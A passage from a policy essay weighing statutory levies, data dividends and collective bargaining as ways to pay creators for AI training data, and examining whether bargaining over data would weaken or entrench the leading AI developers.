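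A levy on sales also requires no proof of which works a model learned from or where it was trained. Getty could not provide such proof in Britain. CEPA's *EU copyright needs reform to spur fair AI* adds that a statutory right to payment would avoid long negotiations, and that opt-outs can leave European languages underrepresented in training data.

A levy would spare developers the problem of tracing each work, but collecting societies would still face much of it when dividing the money. They would have to rely on the same rough measures as they do for voluntary licences. If they paid by readership, for example, most of the money might go to the publishers who already get direct deals.

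### What creators would give up

Under Open Future's plan, an illustrator who did not want a model to learn from her drawings would have to put them behind an access control, where potential clients might not find them. Many site owners now opt their text out of training with a notice in a robots.txt file, which would presumably no longer be enough.

Creators would also give up a market price for a rate that would depend on politics and might have little to do with what the data were worth. Two developers with the same revenue would owe the same amount even if one relied mainly on public writing and the other on data from its own laboratory. If a later government halved the rate, creators could not respond by withholding their work.

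Under a levy, creators would also lose leverage over terms other than money. An illustrator might care less about a fee than about stopping a model from drawing in her style when a user types her name. A group that can refuse training can ask for that restriction, but a levy would give its members only a payment.

Mandatory collective management is a possible compromise. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* notes that it lets the collecting society refuse a licence, which a statutory licence does not. Individual authors would lose their veto, but the society could use its own to bargain over price and terms. For illustrators whose drawings overlap, that may be a better deal than a levy, because a single illustrator's veto gives little bargaining power. It would be a worse deal for a famous photographer who can already sell alone.

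### Objections from rightholders and developers

Levies have few supporters among the organisations that lobby on copyright. In Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026), Keller analysed 432 responses to the Commission's earlier call for evidence. Only seven, including Open Future's own, backed a statutory levy. By comparison, 125 preferred direct licensing, 76 wanted collective licensing, and 40 opposed any new payment. An AI model sorted the responses, and Keller warns that the counts are only orders of magnitude, but support for a levy was very low even allowing for that.

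The responses also suggest who would influence a levy's rate. They included 93 from large corporate rightholders and 86 from collective management organisations, but only 46 from groups of individual creators, 23 from citizens and one from a consumer organisation. With a levy, some of the bargaining would move from developers to Brussels, where the illustrator and the nurse would still need someone to represent them.

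Large publishers have reason to prefer licences because they get most of the direct deals. They might lose less under Open Future's plan than their opposition implies, because recent deals mostly cover retrieval, which they could still license. Publishers who hoped to sell training rights to archives on the open web would lose more. European Business Magazine calls Mistral's plan a "compulsory purchase order", and the phrase fits any levy that removes the opt-out.

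A levy could also breach the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with normal uses of a work or unreasonably harm its author. Wolters Kluwer warns that a statutory licence covering virtually any work could fail this test. Supporters can reply that the EU's existing exception is almost as broad and requires no payment. But that exception lets rightholders opt out, and some of these levies would remove that option.

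Developers can fairly complain that a levy would make them pay for some text that its authors gave away. A company selling access to a model like Comma, which was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, would apparently still owe Open Future's levy. Part of the money would go to open knowledge projects, but the company would save nothing by avoiding the work of authors who wanted payment.

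A high levy might also keep models out of Europe. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* warns that licensing could have a similar effect in Britain. If Britain required imported models to comply with its copyright law, and licences cost a lot compared with what developers could earn there, some developers might delay releasing their best models or withdraw from the market.

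The risk that a developer leaves the EU depends heavily on which revenue the levy covers. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion worldwide, a fifth of it in the EU. A levy of 5 per cent on EU revenue would come to $500 million, and the developer would probably stay. A levy of 6 per cent on global revenue, the middle of Voss's range, would come to $3 billion, or 30 per cent of its EU revenue, and the developer might well leave if its margins were thin.

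### How much a data dividend would pay

A universal data dividend would share the money equally among everyone, on the grounds that almost everybody's data help to train AI. The payments would be small. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). A levy of 5 per cent on a full year at that rate would raise

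$$0.05 \times \$50 \text{ billion} = \$2.5 \text{ billion}.$$

A 5 per cent levy on OpenAI's revenue would give a billion people $2.50 each per year. If each transfer cost 25 cents, a tenth of the money would be spent on sending it. Including two more developers of the same size would raise the dividend to $7.50 before costs. To pay everyone $100, the levy would need to cover $2 trillion in annual revenue, 40 times OpenAI's.

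The same $2.5 billion would make a real difference to a smaller group. The group sizes below are illustrative.

| Who shares the $2.5 billion | Average payment |
|---|---|
| 1 billion people | $2.50 |
| 10 million creators | $250 |
| 1 million registered rightholders | $2,500 |
| 100,000 people who can show that AI cost them work | $25,000 |

A fund for rightholders alone would therefore pay far more per recipient than a dividend would, but most recipients could get less than the average. If the largest thousand of the million rightholders received half the money, each would get $1.25 million, and the others would average about $1,250. A guaranteed share for authors would help only if the law also limited how much of it went to the best-known ones.

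### Contributors, people harmed, or the public

Paying contributors is the easiest option to set up, since collecting societies already have members and ways to pay them. But it would miss some of the people whom data externalities harm most. An illustrator who has never put a drawing online would get nothing, yet she may lose commissions because the model learned from other illustrators. Contributor payments would also go to a dead novelist's estate for ten books, even if the estate had lost no sales.

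A fund for people who lose work would fit the externality better. The legal scholar Martin Senftleben has proposed something close to this, a royalty on AI-generated content for the community of creators. *Remuneration for use of works in text and data mining* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2025) compares his proposal with opt-outs and statutory licences. The main difficulty is proving that AI caused a loss. An illustrator whose income fell by $10,000 may have lost clients to AI, to a recession or to another illustrator. The fund might have to support whole occupations, for example through grants or retraining, in which case some of the money would go to people who had lost nothing.

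The case for paying the public is that a model also learns from people who sell nothing. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* criticises India's plan because it would pay only registered rightholders, which leaves out open projects such as Wikipedia. The recipe writers would probably get nothing either unless they registered. Funding the sites and archives that everyone uses seems more practical than sending each person a few dollars. It might keep some public sources going as people take their questions to chatbots, but it would do little for an illustrator who cannot pay her rent.

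At current revenues, an equal dividend looks like the weakest of these uses. A fund split between affected occupations and public sources would do more good, although lawmakers would have to divide it with very little evidence about who had lost what. Neither share would do much for the nurse, whose chats are private. A dividend would at least pay her $2.50, but she might prefer the company to delete her messages sooner, and she would still need a union or a regulator to get that.

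## Would collective bargaining reduce the concentration of power in frontier AI?

A statutory levy could pay a botanical illustrator and still leave the same few companies in control of the most capable models. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that bargaining could also loosen that control. They want journalists, researchers, artists and other producers of information to appoint representatives to negotiate with AI companies over payment and permitted uses.

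### The case for bargaining as a check on power

Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of supplying one more unit. Another copy of an article or a dataset costs almost nothing, so whoever paid to produce the original struggles to earn the money back. Societies have dealt with this through copyright and patents, secrecy, public funding of research, and monopolies large enough to profit from their own discoveries. Because information was hard to use, experts could also charge for finding the one useful idea in a thousand papers.

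AI makes promising ideas in published research much easier to find, and Vincent and colleagues expect this to favour whoever has the most capital. Suppose a hundred teams use AI to find the same promising drug in published research. Only the few that can pay for clinical trials will be able to sell it. Publishing more research would then add to the power of those few, even though everyone could read it.

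If larger pools of capital earn higher returns, investors have a reason to merge them and to hand decisions to a few people or AI agents. Each merger makes the next more attractive. Vincent and colleagues call the extreme case a "capital singularity", in which a handful of actors, or only one, holds most financial, informational and market power. They also warn that an actor would have to set aside safety and public accountability to win a race for that power.

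Information today is mostly either private or public. A trusted representative could instead hold a large group's information and release it to companies gradually and on conditions. A patients' association with unpublished medical records could ask a developer for payment, reports on how it used the records, or a promise not to use them to set insurance premiums. If there were many such bodies, they would be centres of power outside the AI companies, and their members would have a reason to keep producing information.

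Vincent and colleagues make six recommendations:

| Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|
| Industries and communities that produce information | Pool data, negotiate licences together, and block ways of training without a deal |
| Regulators | Confirm that such joint ventures do not break competition law |
| Machine-learning researchers | Find better ways to measure how data affect a model |
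| Designers of software | Give people clear control over where their data go |
| AI safety advocates | Put money and campaigning behind collective bargaining |
| Large technology companies and AI labs | Accept bargaining, which could build trust, reduce harm and keep their customers able to pay |

Proponents of joint ventures for collective bargaining prefer them to relying on regulation because AI companies have the political influence to weaken new rules, and governments are slow and find it hard to coordinate. Regulation alone also gives nobody a reason to produce local information, such as a town's news. These problems are real, but joint ventures would not avoid them. They would need protection from competition law, so the same governments would have to resist the same lobbying. A venture in one country would also have to bargain with developers that train their models in another.

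One argument against relying on open models to reduce the concentration of power is that the best closed models may stay ahead, and that capital still determines who can profit from the open ones.

### Does AI favour the largest pools of capital?

Vincent and colleagues acknowledge mixed evidence on whether larger companies and funds earn higher returns, but predict that with AI they will. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, cites a finding by Babina and colleagues that growth from AI investment was concentrated among larger firms. This fits the prediction, but an advantage for large firms falls far short of control by one actor. Vincent and colleagues assert that every combination of firms would be worth more than the firms separately, but do not explain why very large organisations would stop becoming slow and hard to manage.

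The cost of using AI has also fallen fast. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found that the computing power needed to reach one modest test score fell 50-fold among major developers in about two years. Over a similar period, the computing power behind the best models rose almost 5,000-fold. A small team can therefore afford a model that would once have been at the frontier, but not one at the frontier today. The case for a capital singularity is strongest in fields where an idea still needs trials, factories or data centres, and weaker in a field like illustration, where a cheap model may be good enough.

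A trained model is also information, so competition should push its price towards zero. This has partly happened. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes how Meta, a latecomer to language models, gave its Llama models away because it could not compete any other way. The leading developers avoid this by keeping their best models secret and by having the computers to run them. Their power depends on this secrecy and hardware at least as much as on their training data.

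### What puts a developer in the lead

Korinek and Vipra divide the inputs to a frontier model into computing power, data and talent. Computing power costs the most, and it also attracts talent, because researchers want to work where they can train the best models. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how this advantage grows as better models bring in customers, whose payments pay for the next generation of computers.

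A well-funded company can enter frontier AI quickly. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-ranked models. xAI also had a close relationship with X, Musk's social network, so proprietary data may have contributed to its rise.

Rising training costs could reduce the number of frontier developers regardless of what happens to data. If frontier models earn $60 billion a year before training costs, and each developer has to spend $10 billion a year on training, the market can support six developers of equal size. If training costs then triple while earnings double, it can support only four. Korinek and Vipra thought it was unclear whether costs or expected profits would grow faster.

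Mertens and colleagues estimated how much computing power matters using data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, with its computing power, release date and developer. They estimated that ten times the computing power would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent. Computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Developer-specific advantages, including good datasets and engineering skill, explained 14 to 18 per cent of the differences across models.

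This seems to leave little for data, but the method hides some of data's influence. Mertens and colleagues calculate computing power as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. If a developer doubles its training text, its measured computing power doubles too, and the whole gain is counted as an effect of computing. The study therefore gives good reason to think that nobody can lead without enormous computing power, but little reason to think that a developer could lead with scarce or bad data.

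Among developers behind the frontier, some got up to 61 times as much out of their computing power as others. If good data explain part of that gap, a collective that withheld such data could hurt efficient challengers more than leaders, who can make up for weaker data by buying more computing power.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each stage of the AI supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

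| Market | Index | Leading firms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | about 1,150 | The largest has 19% |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | The top three have 63% |
| Fast memory for AI chips | 4,174 | The largest has about 57% |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | TSMC has 90% |
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | about 10,000 | ASML has 100% |

The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many developers' models. It probably understates concentration, because OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and the data exclude people who use the ChatGPT app. Even so, data bargaining would not reach the most concentrated markets, such as chip manufacturing, where TSMC needs nothing that a union of illustrators could withhold.

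Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, gives data a much larger role. She argues that companies gain power by combining many kinds of data and controlling who else can use them. Google, for example, trains on YouTube videos but has told other companies that doing so would break YouTube's terms. The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues instead that data do not currently keep newcomers out, because developers can get training data free or buy them. xAI's rapid entry lends the Mercatus position some support, though few newcomers have a social network to draw on for data. Radsch's argument is more convincing as an explanation of how a company with billions of users stays ahead.

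### Do more users lead to better models?

A developer with many users can learn from their chats, improve its model and attract more users. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, model two forms of this loop. In across-user learning, each customer's data improve the product for everyone, as drivers' locations do for a map service, so a firm that wins customers in one period can more easily win customers in the next. In within-user learning, the product improves only for the person using it, as when a thermostat learns the temperatures its owner likes, and that person would lose the improvement by switching to a competitor.

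The leader can still lose its place, because more user data eventually improves a product very little. Suppose an incumbent's chatbot is worth 15 to each user and has stopped improving. An entrant's chatbot is worth 10 at first and gains 2 after each period of use, up to a maximum of 18. If the incumbent charges no more than its costs, the entrant has to offer discounts of 5, 3 and 1 in the first three periods to win customers. Its chatbot is then worth 1 more than the incumbent's in the fourth period and 3 more in each later period, so it recovers its losses by the seventh. If the firms care enough about the future, the entrant wins even if the incumbent cuts its price further. If the entrant's chatbot could never be worth more than 15, the incumbent would keep the market. An entrant with a better product still needs enough money to survive the early losses.

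There is little evidence that across-user learning is strong in language models. Korinek and Vipra accept that chats are useful training data, but judge that chats are not the main source of improvement. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, together had 69 per cent of the generative AI market. By November 2024, 16 labs had models better than the original GPT-4, and users preferred OpenAI's best model to the fourth-ranked lab's in only about 58 per cent of comparisons. If chats had been decisive, OpenAI's lead should have grown. These figures are two years old, however, and developers may learn more from chats now.

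Other markets offer limited guidance. ICLE, a policy centre sceptical of intervention, found few empirical studies of data feedback loops. In Oxera's *Data-enabled learning* (2021), Hagiu and Wright report that better AI and public datasets largely removed the value of unique customer data in applications such as speech recognition. Anthropic's decision to ask users for their chats suggests that chats have some value to a frontier developer, but doesn't show how much.

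Within-user learning may be the stronger force. Hagiu (2024), in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, points out that a model customised for one company improves as its employees use it, which makes switching suppliers costly. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes a similar "data flywheel" for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies learn how to test and adjust that family of models, though public tools can let them reuse some of this work with another family.

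A union of chatbot users could reduce this form of lock-in by winning members the right to move their chats, settings and saved memories to a competitor in a usable form. That right would probably increase competition more than a payment of a few dollars a year.

Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop in which a lab with better internal models can use them to write code and do research, so it builds the next model faster. No outside group can bargain over this loop. If it becomes the main source of a developer's lead, bargaining over human data will have little effect on who leads.

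### How bargaining could entrench the leaders

Korinek and Vipra suggest that free public access to data can reduce the risk of concentration, because new developers can then train models without paying much for data. Collective bargaining would tend to increase that risk by making data more expensive. If a body representing most publishers charged every developer $200 million a year, the fee would be 1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, but twice the revenue of one that earns $100 million. A university group or a developer that gives its models away might have no revenue to pay it from.

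The leading developers have already trained on much of the material that newcomers would need to license. Some also have their own supply. Google, for example, could keep using YouTube while a start-up paid for videos from elsewhere. If fees forced small developers to close, their customers would move to larger ones. In a market where four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, Akimitsu's index would be 3,000. If the smallest firm closed and its customers spread across the others in proportion to their size, the index would rise to about 3,580.

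Exclusive deals could do more damage, and a collective might find them tempting. Suppose a leading developer earns 100 a year while it has no serious competitor. If a challenger got a union's data, it could compete, and each company would earn 40. The challenger would pay at most 40 for the data, but the leader would pay up to 60 to keep the challenger from getting it. A union that cared only about its members' income would sell exclusive rights to the leader.

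Non-exclusive deals can favour large companies too, because they can offer cloud services that a small lab doesn't have. Radsch reports that Reddit's $60 million deals with Google and OpenAI also tied Reddit to Google's cloud service and made OpenAI an advertising partner.

This objection is weaker at the frontier, because a start-up that can't raise $10 billion for computers would not get there even if all data were free. Fees would mainly harm developers of smaller, specialised and open models, but these models give customers an alternative when a leading developer raises its prices.

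### Protecting smaller developers

A ban on exclusive deals would stop the leader in the example from paying 60 to shut out its challenger. A union could put the ban in its own rules, but members might vote to drop it when they saw the offer. Lawmakers could make the ban harder to drop by making it a condition of any exemption from competition law.

Non-exclusive licences could link fees to revenue, as Yahoo's does. At 1 per cent, the two developers above would owe $200 million and $1 million. Vincent and colleagues also suggest that intermediaries could share some data under open licences that exclude only market leaders. Meta used a similar rule for Llama, whose free licence covered only companies with fewer than 700 million monthly users.

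Large companies would look for ways around a size limit. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up, and paid $650 million for a licence instead of buying the company. A leading AI company could similarly let a small partner train a model on exempt data and then license the finished model from it. To prevent this, the exemption would have to lapse once a large company bought the model, hosted it or used it for distillation.

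Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, already limit the leaders' power. Akimitsu finds that Chinese open-weight models handled about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026. Developers have published more than 150,000 adaptations of Qwen, one such family, according to a Hugging Face report cited in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*. This evidence weakens Vincent and colleagues' reply to supporters of open models, although heavy use on one platform does not give anyone control of the most capable systems. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* adds that open models still depend on advanced chips, large cloud companies and plenty of funding.

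Governments could fund public models and the computers to run them. *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) warns that funding one without the other may fail. If a government publishes a model but provides no computers, the owners of the chips keep control. If it provides computers but rations access to closed models, whoever runs the scheme becomes the new gatekeeper. A public model would also need training data, which a collective could offer free or cheaply on condition that the model stayed open.

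RadicalxChange proposes combining open models with closed data that a collective controls. A cooperative of hospitals, for example, could adapt an open model to its own scans without a frontier developer's permission. The adapted model might be very good at reading scans, but it would not compete with a frontier model on most other work.

Lawmakers could also make the largest companies share their data. Mayer-Schönberger (2025), in *Why Data Should Be Shared*, prefers this to breaking up large platforms, which he thinks would treat the symptoms of data concentration but not its cause. Compulsory sharing could cover Google's own data, which a licence for outside material does not. But it can conflict with users' privacy, and it may weaken competition for customers. Hagiu and Wright find that firms expecting to share their data have less reason to win customers with low prices, so users can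 end up worse off.

### Payment, influence and market power

Arguments for collective bargaining often treat three outcomes as one: a fairer share of revenue, a say over how companies use models, and fewer or weaker dominant firms. A group could win one without the others. For example, if every developer paid creators 10 per cent of its revenue, a company with half the market could keep that share.

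An AI developer that pays royalties for training data could still charge monopoly prices. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, identify conditions in which market power harms displaced workers twice. Their real wages may fall when cheap AI arrives, and they lose again when its price rises. A royalty would give a displaced illustrator some income, but it would not lower the price of AI.

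Judging by the trials, licences and contracts so far, the institutions have roughly these prospects:

| Institution | Fairer share of revenue | Say over use | Weaker dominant firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Possible, but seldom the aim | Good for data that developers have not copied | Only if it favours smaller developers |
| Data union | Small sums, unless most people with similar data join | Some, such as shorter retention of chats | Some, if members can move their data to a competitor |
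| Data cooperative | Small sums | Good for members' own records | Some, if it builds specialised models |
| Collective licence | Good, mainly for use in AI answers | Some, such as rules on display and credit | Unlikely, and flat fees could strengthen them |
| Labour union | A share of the employer's deals | Good within the workplace | Very little |
| Statutory levy | Good, if lawmakers pass one | Almost none | Unlikely, unless the money funds alternatives |

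A say over how a model is used is only valuable to a bargaining group if the group can tell whether the developer keeps its promises. Illustrators could easily test a promise that a model won't draw in the style of a named member, but would find it much harder to check that a developer had kept the model out of military planning.

Private data can give a group some influence even without a deal. Vincent and colleagues point out that testing a powerful model properly requires information it has never seen. A group of hospitals could keep a thousand diagnosed cases secret, test each new model on them and publish the results so that doctors could avoid models that did badly. The hospitals would have to run the tests without letting the developer keep the cases, because the next model might otherwise be trained on them.

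### Could the representatives become too powerful?

A group strong enough to bargain with a frontier developer could also misuse its power. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that collective action could create a "labor cartel" that is unhealthy for markets.

Adding a data monopoly to a developer monopoly can leave customers worse off. Suppose the most that customers would pay for an AI service is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the service costs nothing to run. A monopoly developer with free data charges 0.50 and serves half of the customers. If a data monopoly then charges the developer for each use, its most profitable fee is 0.50. The developer raises its price to 0.75 and serves only a quarter of the customers. Economists call this double marginalisation. A lump-sum fee, as in Dai and colleagues' scheme, would avoid the second markup, but Henderson and Lakoubay recommend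 charging per use.

A fee based on revenue protects small developers from high costs, but it could also give the collective a stake in the success of the largest developers. A collective that receives 10 per cent of a developer's revenue earns more when the developer grows, so its managers might oppose measures that would help smaller competitors.

Competition between collectives would limit the power of each, but two unions of illustrators who draw the same plants would undercut each other. A single union would avoid this, but it could decide who may train an image model on its members' drawings and on what terms. RadicalxChange would let individuals opt out of such collectives. This protects people who disagree with the union, but when members' work overlaps, one illustrator's departure puts very little pressure on the union's managers.

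Vincent and colleagues hope for several lasting centres of power. This seems most feasible with separate bodies for fields whose data can't replace each other, such as medical records, music and news. The abstract of the published version limits the proposal to small and medium-sized producers, which would help keep the largest publishers from running these bodies. Each body would still have a near-monopoly in its own field, so members would need to be able to see its accounts and vote out its managers.
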